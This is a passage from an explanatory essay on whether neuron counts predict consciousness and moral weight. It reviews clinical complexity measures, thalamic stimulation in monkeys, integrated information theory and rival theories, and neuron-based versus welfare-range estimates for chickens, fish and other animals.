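One person also had an index of 0.46 during the stage of sleep in which most vivid dreams occur, and reported a dream on waking. This suggests that the index tracks experience rather than responsiveness. Later work with the anaesthetic ketamine supports this. People given enough ketamine stop responding, but their index stays high and they often report vivid dreams afterwards.

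The conscious and unconscious groups in the table don't overlap, but the gap between them is tiny. The highest value without consciousness was 0.31, and the lowest in a minimally conscious patient was 0.32. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested 150 people who could report, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 classified all of them correctly.

The team then tested patients who could not report whether they were aware. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports a sensitivity of 94% in 38 minimally conscious patients, so the index missed two. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. Nine of the 43 vegetative patients also scored above the threshold. They may have been aware but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Nobody can yet tell which, because the diagnosis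 depends on the behaviour that the index is meant to replace.

A low score is less informative than a high one, because a pulse that hits damaged cortex may produce a weak response even if the person is aware. The index also cannot test for consciousness without a cortex, because it measures only how the cortex responds. A child with hydranencephaly would have little or no working cortex to stimulate, so the lack of a response would not settle the dispute between Merker and his critics.

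### Waking monkeys by stimulating the thalamus

The thalamus, deep in the brain, exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex. Researchers have stimulated its central part in anaesthetised monkeys to see whether this restores consciousness while the drug is still acting. The number and density of the monkeys' neurons do not change during the experiment.

In 2021 André Bastos and colleagues reported one such experiment in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*. They gave monkeys propofol until the animals stopped responding, then stimulated the central thalamus 180 times a second. They scored each monkey's arousal from 0 to 6, according to whether it opened its eyes, moved its limbs more and blinked at a puff of air. The stimulation aroused the monkeys and partly restored their waking patterns of brain activity. *Brain state identification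 and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* describes a similar experiment by Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues, who used 50 pulses a second.

Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, found that electrically stimulating one part of the thalamus caused arousal, which ended when the current stopped. Activity increased in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, and the cortex again responded to unexpected changes in a series of sounds. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus had none of these effects.

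Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) report in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* that stimulating the thalamus can raise or lower consciousness, depending on the target and settings. In their experiment, some stimulation made monkeys stare vacantly for long periods.

These experiments are strong evidence that activity in the thalamus can switch an anaesthetised brain into a more wakeful state. They are weaker evidence that the monkeys had experiences, because vegetative patients can also open their eyes and move. The response to unexpected sounds is more suggestive of awareness than eye-opening, but doesn't prove it. The samples are also small. The stimulation data in *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* come from two monkeys. People can report what they experienced, and Coppola cites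 studies in which stimulating the thalamus was associated with better outcomes in minimally conscious patients. But these patients already had some awareness, so their improvement doesn't show that stimulation can create it.

### From states to species

Doctors can use the complexity index to judge whether a patient is conscious because researchers calibrated it on people who could report their experiences. No other animal can do this. In 2020 Alessandro Arena and colleagues used a version of the index in rats and found that it fell under general anaesthesia. This suggests that researchers can use the index to compare the same rat awake and anaesthetised. It doesn't show that a rat and a person with the same score are equally conscious.

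If an awake animal with a small cortex scored 0.25, it could mean that the animal is less conscious than a person, or that its cortex has too few distinct areas to produce a more complicated response. We couldn't use the human threshold to tell which. Even among healthy people who are awake, scores range from 0.44 to 0.67, and there is no evidence that the person with the highest score has 50% more experience than the person with the lowest.

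Neuron number alone also doesn't predict how aware a brain is at a given moment. A person in dreamless sleep has about 1,600 times as many cortical neurons as an awake mouse, but if mice feel anything, the mouse is more aware then. An awake person may still be much more aware than an awake mouse, and the extra neurons may be the reason.

The cerebellum evidence is more useful for comparing species because it indicates which neurons are relevant. An elephant has only about six billion neurons outside the cerebellum, compared with about 17 billion in a person. If the cerebellum contributes as little to awareness in elephants as it seems to in people, the elephant's larger total is no reason to think it is more aware than we are. The human cases show that awareness can survive the loss of many neurons, but not how it changes with the number that remain, so the elephant's lower number outside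 the cerebellum doesn't show that it is less aware either.

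## What theories of consciousness say about number and wiring

A theory of consciousness might show how experience changes as a brain gains neurons, which clinical cases can't. If we knew what makes a system conscious, we could work out whether a larger brain has more of it.

The leading theories of consciousness all have implications for wiring, but none gives neuron density a role of its own. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* points out that most require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. They differ on how far the feedback has to reach and what else a conscious system needs.

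### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004 and has revised it several times with colleagues. It starts from features that he thinks every experience has. Each experience is specific, so seeing a blue book rules out countless other experiences. It is also unified, so a person sees a blue book, not a grey book and a separate patch of blue. Tononi argues that a conscious system must have matching physical features. Its present state must constrain its own past and future states, and the whole system must do this beyond what its parts do separately. He calls this integrated information and measures it as Φ (phi).

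Integrated information theory holds that consciousness requires information to be integrated. *Qualia* gives the example of a camera sensor made of a million light detectors, each either on or off. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so each image carries a million bits. But no detector affects any other. Cutting the chip into a million pieces would leave every detector working as before, so the chip as a whole has no integrated information.

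To test whether a system is integrated, theorists cut it on paper:

1. They divide the system into parts and remove the influence of one part on another.
2. They work out how much less the system's present state then reveals about its previous and next states.
3. They repeat this for every possible division and keep the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for the size of the parts.
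4. If that cut makes no difference at all, the system is not a single whole and has no experience of its own.
5. If several integrated systems overlap, only the most integrated one counts as conscious.

A very small circuit can pass this test. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes one with two elements, a light detector and a memory. The detector has two inputs from outside and one from the memory, and it switches on if at least two of the three are active. The memory switches on just after the detector does, which makes the detector more sensitive to the next light. Each element affects the other, so any cut makes a difference. Φ is 1, and according to the theory the circuit has a minimal experience.

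In a feed-forward network with a billion units in ten layers, signals travel only from the first layer towards the last, so the later layers don't affect the first. Removing any influence of the later layers on the first therefore changes nothing, and the network's Φ is zero, as it would be with a trillion units.

A feed-forward network can behave like a looped one for a limited number of steps. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* compares a looped circuit, whose Φ is 0.76, with a larger feed-forward network that responds identically to all 6,561 possible inputs over four steps. According to integrated information theory, only the looped circuit is conscious. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) object that no experiment could confirm this. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, and the two systems would report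 and do the same things.

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, proposed testing the theory on people first and then extending it to less certain cases. That extension is reasonable for other mammals, whose brains have the same general plan as ours. It is less convincing for systems built very differently, where the theory's conclusions are most likely to differ from those drawn from behaviour.

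### How number and wiring combine

In the latest version of the theory, the cuts decide which units form a whole. Φ then adds up the contribution of each group of units that makes a difference its members don't make separately, plus the contributions of overlaps among these groups' causes and effects. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) calculates Φ for several six-unit networks that are in the same on-off state but wired differently.

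| Wiring | What it forms | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, weakly linked | Three separate systems of two units | Low for each |
| A one-way ring | One system of six units | 7.65 |
| A lattice of units with different connections | One system of six units | 6,747 |

The lattice and the ring both have six units, but the lattice's integrated information (Φ) is almost 900 times the ring's. The weakly linked pairs resemble the cerebellum, and integrated information theory uses these weak links to explain why people can be aware without a cerebellum.

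Number matters as well, because it limits how high Φ can go. A network of n units has at most 2ⁿ − 1 groups that contribute, and the number of possible overlaps grows much faster still:

maximum overlaps = 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1

Six units can form 63 groups and about 9 × 10¹⁸ overlaps, while seven can form 127 groups and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ overlaps. A few extra units could therefore add a great deal to a well-wired network, whereas a ring gains only one contributing group for each extra unit. Tononi and Koch expect experience to become richer as neurons and connections increase, all else being equal, but they stress that a larger number alone does not guarantee richer experience.

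In integrated information theory, silent neurons contribute to Φ if they could still fire. In one five-unit network, Φ was 10.79 with a certain unit on and slightly higher with it off. Fixing that unit permanently off reduced Φ to 3.31. A count of living neurons is therefore closer to what Φ measures than a scan of which neurons are active.

However, a whole-brain count would include many neurons that don't belong to the conscious system. Tononi and his colleagues think this system lies mainly in the back of the cortex, so most prefrontal neurons would add little to experience. The system's borders can also change without any neurons dying. About 200 million fibres connect the hemispheres, and the theory predicts that if traffic along them gradually decreased, one mind would suddenly become two. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so it might have one large conscious system or several.

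The theory's units might not be single neurons. They are whichever units give the highest Φ, and Tononi and Koch allow that these could be small groups of neurons. If each unit were a group of 100 neurons, a person's 16 billion cortical neurons would form 160 million units. A species with twice as many neurons in each group, but the same number of groups, might be no more conscious.

Density could matter indirectly if tight packing let neurons form more connections or exchange signals faster. Tononi and Koch mention that feedback circuits in the bee brain are up to ten times as dense as those in mammalian neocortex. They don't conclude that bees have rich experience, because they can't tell whether the relevant part of the bee brain works more like a cortex or a cerebellum.

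Nobody can settle such questions by calculating Φ, which requires comparing the ways a network can be cut into parts. Even if we consider only cuts into two parts, a six-unit network has 31, and the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has about 4 × 10⁹⁰. More fundamentally, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for a brain. The formula assumes that a system's next state depends only on its present one, but in the usual models of the brain it also depends on earlier states. Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and the perturbational complexity index, which doctors use to detect awareness, is at best a rough stand-in. Theorists who say that a person has a higher Φ than a mouse are therefore making an informed guess from anatomy.

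### The grid objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that if Φ is the amount of consciousness, some machines that do very little should be more conscious than people. He described a system that only applies one fixed mathematical operation, similar to the error-correcting codes in DVD players. Every large set of outputs depends on every large set of inputs, so the system is highly integrated. Aaronson used an older formula for Φ and calculated that a version with 10¹⁴ variables would have a higher Φ than any plausible value for the human brain.

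Tononi accepted that even a flat grid of simple logic gates would be conscious, in a reply that Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* quotes. Aaronson estimates that the grid's Φ grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with 100 times as many gates has ten times the Φ. A single row of gates, by contrast, has a tiny Φ however long it is.

To make this more believable, Tononi asks us to stare at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes a vast number of places arranged left and right, above and below, near and far from one another. He argues that something physical must produce this structure, and that a grid has the right kind of connections. Aaronson answers that a rope also looks structured, with every point to the left or right of every other, yet according to the theory a row of gates has no experience.

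Aaronson's better argument is that if common opinion can confirm the theory, it should also be able to count against it. Tononi counts it in the theory's favour that the theory implies the cerebellum is unconscious, as nearly everyone believes. But the theory also implies that a grid of logic gates is conscious, which nearly everyone denies, and there he asks us to trust the theory instead.

In a newer reply, Barrett and colleagues argue that a grid whose gates all stay inactive would have an unchanging experience of empty space, without even a sense of time passing. Its Φ would be high, but its experience would be extremely simple. This makes the prediction less absurd, but then Φ alone doesn't measure how much experience a system has in any ordinary sense. The reply also doesn't cover a grid whose gates keep switching on and off.

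A more modest position, which Aaronson allows could be true, is that integration is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. *The Problem with Phi* points out that a grid lacks the memory and executive control that accompany consciousness in mammals. On this view, a brain with few integrated neurons might have little experience, but having many wouldn't guarantee a lot.

### Feedback, broadcasting and the midbrain

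In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience begins when later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. When a person looks at a face, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, a stage Lamme thinks is unconscious. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The unproductive search for simple solutions to consciousness* (2020), he saw no reason to require activity across the whole brain and concluded that local feedback in the sensory cortex is enough. On this theory, more neurons would add experience only if they joined such feedback circuits. The blogger objects that, without the emotional responses that depend on wider activity, local feedback would produce at most a fragment of an experience.

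In global workspace theory, specialised systems for vision, hearing, memory and so on work unconsciously and in parallel. Some information gains access to a shared network, which amplifies it and broadcasts it to the other systems. This broadcasting makes the information conscious, and local feedback alone is not enough. In people, the network depends on long-range connections, especially those of the prefrontal cortex. It can hold very little at once, so an animal with a larger visual cortex might have more possible experiences without having more at any one moment.

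According to higher-order theories, seeing red consciously requires the brain to represent red and also to represent itself as seeing red. Extra neurons in the visual cortex would then add nothing to conscious experience unless the higher-order system, which forms the second representation, registered their activity. How large that system must be depends on the version of the theory. It could be small if it only marks a visual state as one's own, but if it supplies the details of the experience, it needs enough neurons to represent them.

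Bjorn Merker, who studied children born with almost no cortex, places basic experience in the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain. In his account, this region combines information about the animal's surroundings, actions and needs so that the animal can choose what to do next. The upper brainstem contains less than 1% of the neurons in a human brain. If Merker is right, a species could have a hundred times as many cortical neurons as another without being any more likely to feel pain, although its experiences might be more detailed.

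In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended this argument to insects. They proposed that parts of the insect brain build a similar model of the moving body in its surroundings, so a bee could have experiences with fewer than a million neurons. They did not think *C. elegans* has such a model. Their proposal depends on the midbrain being sufficient for experience in vertebrates, which is still disputed. Even if it is sufficient, insect circuits might perform the same function without producing experience.

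The table shows what each theory implies if we take it literally.

| Theory | Least machinery required | What extra neurons could add |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Two units in a loop | Much more experience, if the wiring integrates them |
| Recurrent processing | A sensory circuit with feedback | More content, if they join feedback circuits |
| Global workspace | Several specialised systems and a way to broadcast to them | More possible content, but little more at once |
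| Higher-order | A state and a representation of that state | Little, unless they enrich the higher-order representation |
| Midbrain | A combined model of body, surroundings and needs | More detail, but not a better chance of feeling something |

None of these minimums is a number of neurons, and engineers could probably meet most of them with very few parts. In 2007 Michael Herzog and colleagues argued that, for each of several models of consciousness, a tiny network meets the stated conditions, although hardly anyone would call it conscious. They called this the small network argument. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* that every theory should address this problem. Tononi does so by accepting that tiny systems have tiny experiences. The other theories would need an extra condition, and a minimum number of neurons would be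 arbitrary without a reason for it.

### The 2025 test in *Nature*

Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed in advance on an experiment that could count against either theory. People who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

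The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot two particular targets, so most pictures required no response. Functional MRI located brain activity in 120 people, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, tracked the timing of activity in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

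| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Predicted the posterior cortex. Supported | Predicted that it would also be in the prefrontal cortex. Supported for the type of picture, mostly not for its orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Predicted activity that lasts as long as the picture. Supported for the type of picture, not for its orientation | Predicted a prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes. The second burst was missing |
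| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the posterior cortex. Failed | Predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. Failed on the planned measure, but appeared on another one |

The biggest problem for global workspace theory was the lack of a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture vanished. The theory predicts one because the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded when the picture appeared. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about which way a face was turned, even though participants could plainly see the direction. This is a problem for higher-order theories too, if they hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the details of visual experience.

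Integrated information theory's least successful prediction was about connectivity, which, under the theory, determines what a person experiences. The early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects were predicted to stay synchronized for as long as the picture was shown, but they synchronized only briefly. However, only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, so the recordings could have missed longer synchrony.

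Ferrante and colleagues did not judge one theory better than another. They tested each theory's predictions about where and when activity occurs, not its mathematical or computational core, so supporters could keep the core and change the predicted location. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of global workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

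The experiment didn't compare brains with different numbers of neurons, so it can't show whether more neurons mean more experience. Its results do weaken the assumption that prefrontal neurons matter most for visual experience. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, so evidence from other species may follow.

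### Does awareness have degrees?

The claim that more neurons mean more experience assumes that experience comes in amounts. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, asks what this could mean. According to the theory, a grid with ten times the Φ of a person's brain would have ten times the "amount" of consciousness. But nobody thinks the grid has ten times as many experiences, or that sounds seem ten times as loud to it. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* considers other meanings, such as how much information an experience contains or how much of it is available for thought, and finds that these don't fit either.

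In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised the common practice of ranking states such as coma, sedation and wakefulness by a single level of consciousness. They argued that being conscious of more things is different from being more conscious. A sighted person is aware of colours that a blind person is not, but is no more conscious. They also argued that states differ in several ways at once, so one state isn't always clearly at a higher level than another. For example, a dreamer may have vivid experiences but be unable to answer a question, while a lightly sedated patient may answer simple questions but notice little.

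In 2023, the philosopher Andrew Lee defended the view that consciousness comes in degrees. He argued that the main objections fail, that whether the view is true depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories imply it. A sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious wouldn't rule out degrees, just as cars are either moving or not but moving cars differ in speed.

Lee and his opponents disagree more about whether one creature can be more conscious than another than about whether experiences differ in measurable ways. Integrated information theory fits Lee's view most easily, because Φ is a quantity. Yet Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, would replace Φ with several measures, including its average over time, how much the contents of experience change and how complex those contents are. They doubt even these could capture everything that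 matters, such as the capacity to suffer.

For animals, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed five dimensions in 2020:

- perceptual richness, or how much detail an animal senses
- evaluative richness, or how varied and intense its good and bad feelings are
- unity, or how far its experience at one moment forms a whole
- temporality, or how far its experience joins up over time
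- selfhood, or its awareness of itself as distinct from the world

Perceptual richness may itself need several scores, because an animal can have detailed vision and a poor sense of smell.

A single ranking can fail even if we know every score. Imagine a bird that hunts by sight and a nearly blind mammal that lives in a burrow. The scores, out of ten, are invented:

| Dimension | Hunter | Burrower |
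|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 9 | 4 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 8 |
| Unity | 5 | 7 |
| Temporality | 6 | 3 |
| Selfhood | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The hunter ranks first if all five dimensions count equally. If evaluative richness counts twice, the burrower ranks first, scoring 5.3 to the hunter's 4.8. People could reasonably choose different weights depending on whether they want to know which animal sees more or which can suffer more. The ranking would hold under any weights only if one animal scored at least as high as the other on every dimension.

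Suppose the hunter also has twice as many neurons as the burrower, because its visual areas are large. Ranking the two by neuron count would then put the hunter first on every dimension. Even an accurate count could fail to reflect the burrower's stronger feelings, which might depend on a small group of cells deep in its brain.

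## Judging animals' awareness and moral weight from neuron counts

People who judge animals' awareness from neuron counts usually argue that species with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent species are more aware. Readers can easily confuse these two claims. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's essay in Nautilus starts from the idea that neurons generate "conscious cognition" and infers that an animal with more of them should have greater cognitive abilities. The essay's evidence concerns cognitive abilities, but a reader could think it was also about consciousness.

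Similar reasoning appears in discussions of moral weight, which is how much one animal's welfare should count compared with another's. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests neuron counts as a very rough way to weigh animals' interests. In 2020 the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears compared such a measure to using people's consumption as a stand-in for their wellbeing. These writers want a number for decisions that affect several species, such as whether to spend money on hospitals or on better conditions for hens, and they don't claim that neurons matter in themselves.

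### Testing the two steps

Species with more pallial neurons do better in some cognitive tests, which gives some support to inferring intelligence from neuron counts. Inferring awareness from intelligence has very little support, because nobody can measure awareness across species and compare it with intelligence. Even among people, we don't assume that intelligence makes pain stronger, for example that a clever adult feels a burn more than a toddler does.

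Neuron count might not predict awareness even if both correlated fairly strongly with intelligence. If neuron count correlated with intelligence at 0.7, and intelligence with awareness at 0.6, the correlation between neuron count and awareness could be anything from −0.15 to 0.99.

A better case for using neuron counts doesn't depend on intelligence. To feel pain, an animal probably needs to represent its body, register how bad the damage is and link this to behaviour, all of which take neurons. Researchers can also count neurons, but they can't yet measure a brain's total processing capacity. And most economic analyses give animals' welfare no weight, so even a crude measure might be an improvement.

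MacAskill gives a different reason. Pain results from the activity of certain neurons, so he thinks it shouldn't matter whether those neurons belong to one person or to 400 chickens. But dividing neurons among 400 brains changes what they can do together. Anaesthesia also removes experience without removing any neurons. He could reply that he is comparing awake brains, but he would still need a reason to think that experience grows in proportion to neuron number.

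### Duplicating a brain

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so there would be nothing wrong with making the copy. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause new suffering. Bostrom finds both conclusions hard to believe.

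Even if two brains have twice as much experience as one, it doesn't follow that a single brain with twice as many neurons does too. In another case from his paper, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, then imagines doubling every component. Each logic gate becomes two gates side by side, whose outputs merge before they reach the next pair. The computer still performs the computation only once, so Bostrom concludes that it has only one experience. A second would appear only if a large enough part of the circuit ran separately for long enough to support an experience on its own.

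Bostrom also thinks experience could come in fractions. A computer whose parts were unreliable but happened to run the program correctly might support, say, 0.85 of a mind. But this fraction depends on how reliable the parts are, and adding more parts wouldn't necessarily change it.

Extra neurons in an animal's brain don't usually form a complete second brain. They might add detail, store memories, control a larger body or average out noise. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to count two chickens in pain as twice as bad as one, but it doesn't show how one chicken compares with one person.

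### Shriver's critique

Adam Shriver gives the fullest critique of neuron counts in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a 2022 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He assumes that only good and bad feelings matter morally, so he asks whether more neurons make such feelings stronger.

Studies of people show no simple relationship between pain and the amount of brain tissue or activity. One found that people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to pain, but chronic pain more often goes with reduced volume in areas linked to pain. In brain scans, activity in several regions rises as a person reports more pain, but people who rate their pain eight out of ten differ in how much activity they show. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a computer to recognise acute pain from scans with over 90% accuracy. It relied on decreases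 in activity in some areas as well as increases in others, so the number of active neurons alone would not have been enough to identify pain.

These studies are good evidence against a simple rule that more active neurons mean more pain. They are weaker evidence about how chickens compare with people, because they compared people with one another and none counted neurons.

Shriver also argues that a neuron has no moral value by itself, because the same neuron could be part of a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for something neutral. In another thought experiment, he replaces one connection in a small network with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, it would matter 62.5% more, even though every input still produces the same output.

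Real brains tend to remove redundant neurons, as Shriver acknowledges, so extra neurons usually add some capacity. The example is a strong objection to the view that neurons matter in themselves, but a weaker one to using neuron counts as a proxy.

His more general argument is that pain helps an animal respond appropriately to damage, and evolution could make that response depend on a few neurons or on many. Any response also has a maximum, such as running away as fast as possible. There is therefore no obvious reason for pain to keep getting stronger as a brain gains neurons.

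Shriver also doubts that intelligence increases suffering. A person at the dentist can remember that the pain will soon be over, while an animal that can't do this may suffer more. But a person can also spend weeks dreading the appointment.

More neurons might let an animal distinguish more levels of pain and pleasure. Drawing on unpublished work by the philosopher Henry Shevlin, Shriver describes two ways this could happen. Suppose a fish has ten levels of pain and a person has 100. If each level is an equal step up, the person's worst pain is ten times as bad as the fish's. But if the worst pain is the same for both, the person only distinguishes smaller differences in pain. In 2025 Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim made a similar distinction between the range of an animal's feelings and their resolution, and argued that either can evolve without the other. Nobody knows whether extra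 neurons tend to increase range or resolution.

Some abilities that matter morally may require a minimum number of neurons. Shriver accepts this but points out that bees do many things that once seemed to need a large brain. He thinks it is better to test for the abilities that matter than to guess from a neuron count.

Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one input among several in an estimate of moral weight. In his shorter summary for Rethink Priorities, he also writes that the three strongest arguments for using the counts as a proxy "all fail". That seems too strong for the argument about minimum numbers, since he accepts its premise and includes neuron counts in the estimate partly for that reason.

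### Replies to Shriver

One commenter on Rethink Priorities' summary pointed out that people who use neuron counts often assume that brains have experiences their owners can't report. Studies that compare brain scans with what people report can't test this. Shriver replied that a separate report would cover hidden experiences, and that he doubted most supporters of neuron counts were relying on this assumption.

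Another commenter imagined two robots in a room. One prefers the light on and runs on a single server. The other prefers the dark and runs on 1,000 servers, which all do the same calculations and vote on what the robot does. The commenter thinks we should turn off the light, because the second robot's experience happens 1,000 times. Bostrom's argument supports this, since each server runs the complete program. But a large brain would be similar only if it contained many complete copies of the circuits that produce suffering, and there is little evidence that any brain does.

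A third commenter gave a better reply to Shriver's objection that processing capacity also depends on connections and signal speed. If brains with more neurons also tend to have more connections, neuron count could predict processing capacity well even if it were only a minor cause of it. This is plausible for species as different as bees and people, but it doesn't show that processing capacity predicts how strongly an animal feels.

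A fourth objected that neuron counts are available for many more species than the behavioural tests Shriver prefers. The reply recommended the encephalization quotient (EQ) as the best single alternative. EQ would be a poor choice for farmed animals, because farmers have bred many of them to be heavy. A meat chicken with the same brain as its wild ancestor but three times the body mass would have an EQ only half as high.

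### A chicken and a person

Shriver gives an example of how counts could guide a decision. Suppose we can raise the welfare of either ten people or 5,000 chickens by two points on a ten-point scale. A person has 86 billion neurons and a chicken has about 220 million, so a person counts 390 times as much:

ten people: 10 × 2 = 20

5,000 chickens: 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 ≈ 26

Helping the chickens is slightly better by this calculation. Shriver gets 12.8 for the chickens and concludes that we should help the people, but he did not multiply by the two points each chicken gains, which would bring the total to 25.6.

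We could instead count only neurons in the cortex or pallium. The red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, has 27.6% of its neurons in its pallium, according to a calculation in the comments. If chickens have the same proportion, they have about 61 million pallial neurons, compared with 16 billion neurons in the human cortex.

Rethink Priorities prefers a third measure, the welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst experiences an animal can have, compared with the same gap in people. The group's researchers looked for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, combined several models and adjusted for the chance that a species feels nothing. The table shows how each measure changes the example, in which the value of helping the ten people is always 20.

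| Measure | Weight of a chicken (person = 1) | Value of helping 5,000 chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 0.0026 | 26 |
| Neurons in the cortex or pallium | 0.0038 | 38 |
| Welfare range, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 20 |
| Welfare range, median | 0.332 | 3,320 |
| Welfare range, 95th percentile | 0.869 | 8,690 |

Compared with counting neurons in the whole brain, counting only those in the pallium gives a chicken about one and a half times as much moral weight, while using the median welfare range gives it almost 130 times as much. The difference between measures is even larger for shrimp. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, but Bob Fischer, who led the welfare range work, later put its welfare range at 8% of a person's.

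A weight of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's feelings and a person's feelings can be at a given moment. It doesn't mean that three chickens' lives are worth one person's, because people live much longer than chickens.

The welfare ranges also have serious problems. *Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities's moral weights* objects that the main model records each trait only as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social even though bonobos have far more complicated social lives. A longer list of traits that included many narrow abilities would probably favour more sophisticated animals. The method also gives bees a higher median welfare range than salmon, which the researchers find implausible.

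*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* defends the more modest conclusion that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. This is a reasonable best guess if the traits indicate how intense an animal's pain can be. But the estimates for chickens are so uncertain that their range includes the weight based on neuron counts.

The two approaches can even fit the same formula. One commenter found that a power law roughly reproduces Fischer's later estimates:

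welfare range ≈ (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^0.188

For a chicken, this gives 0.33. An exponent of 1 gives 0.0026, the weight based on the chicken's neuron count. But the commenter chose the exponent to fit the estimates, so the match isn't independent evidence that neurons matter. Large animals also have heavier brains and use more energy, so brain mass or energy use might fit just as well.

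Another difficulty with treating neuron counts as one input among several is that the result can depend on whose value we fix. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a person counts 390 times as much as a chicken and a 50% chance that they count equally. If we fix the person's value at 1, the chicken's expected value is about 0.5, so one person is worth about two chickens. If we fix the chicken's value at 1, the person's expected value is about 196. This is a version of the two-envelope problem. Rethink Priorities fixes the human value, which tends to favour small animals, but fixing the chicken's value would be just as arbitrary.

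### Farmed fish

Some estimates of moral weight use neuron counts that are far too low for farmed fish, because the available counts came from very small fish. One online calculator that ranks foods by the suffering they cause has used 10 million neurons for a salmon, the figure for a zebrafish weighing less than a gram. A three-kilogram salmon weighs about 4,000 times as much.

A curve fitted to 131 species predicts that a salmon has 1.9 billion neurons. This is probably too high, because the large animals in the sample were mainly birds and mammals, whose brains are roughly 15 times as big as those of fish of the same weight. Dividing by 15 gives about 130 million. A person would then have about 660 times as many neurons as a salmon, instead of the calculator's figure of 8,600 times. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, a salmon would have about 13 times the moral weight it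 has in the calculator.

The corrected figure is still a guess. A guppy weighs about 0.4 grams and has about 4.3 million neurons. If neuron number grows with the square root of body mass, a three-kilogram salmon would have about 370 million. Starting from the zebrafish instead gives over 600 million. Counting the neurons of full-grown salmon and carp would cost little compared with the money that depends on the answer, since farms kill more than 50 billion fish a year.

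A better neuron count wouldn't show how much a salmon suffers. But Rethink Priorities suspects its welfare ranges for carp and salmon are too low because researchers have studied these fish so little. Neuron counts and welfare ranges may therefore both undervalue farmed fish.

### What people's moral judgements follow

If most people's moral judgements matched neuron counts, that might be some evidence that the counts track something important. In 2019 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked 50 of his online followers how many animals of various species were equal in moral value to one adult human. The median answers were close to the ratios of human to animal cortical neurons. A reader repeated the survey with 263 paid participants, who valued animals much more highly than Alexander's followers had.

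Rethink Priorities then surveyed 526 Americans and found that the difference depended largely on how researchers handled responses from people who thought no number of animals could equal a human. The table shows the median number of animals that people considered equal to one human.

| Animal | Human cortical neurons for each of the animal's | Alexander's survey | Rethink Priorities, everyone | Rethink Priorities, only those who gave a number |
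|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 75 |

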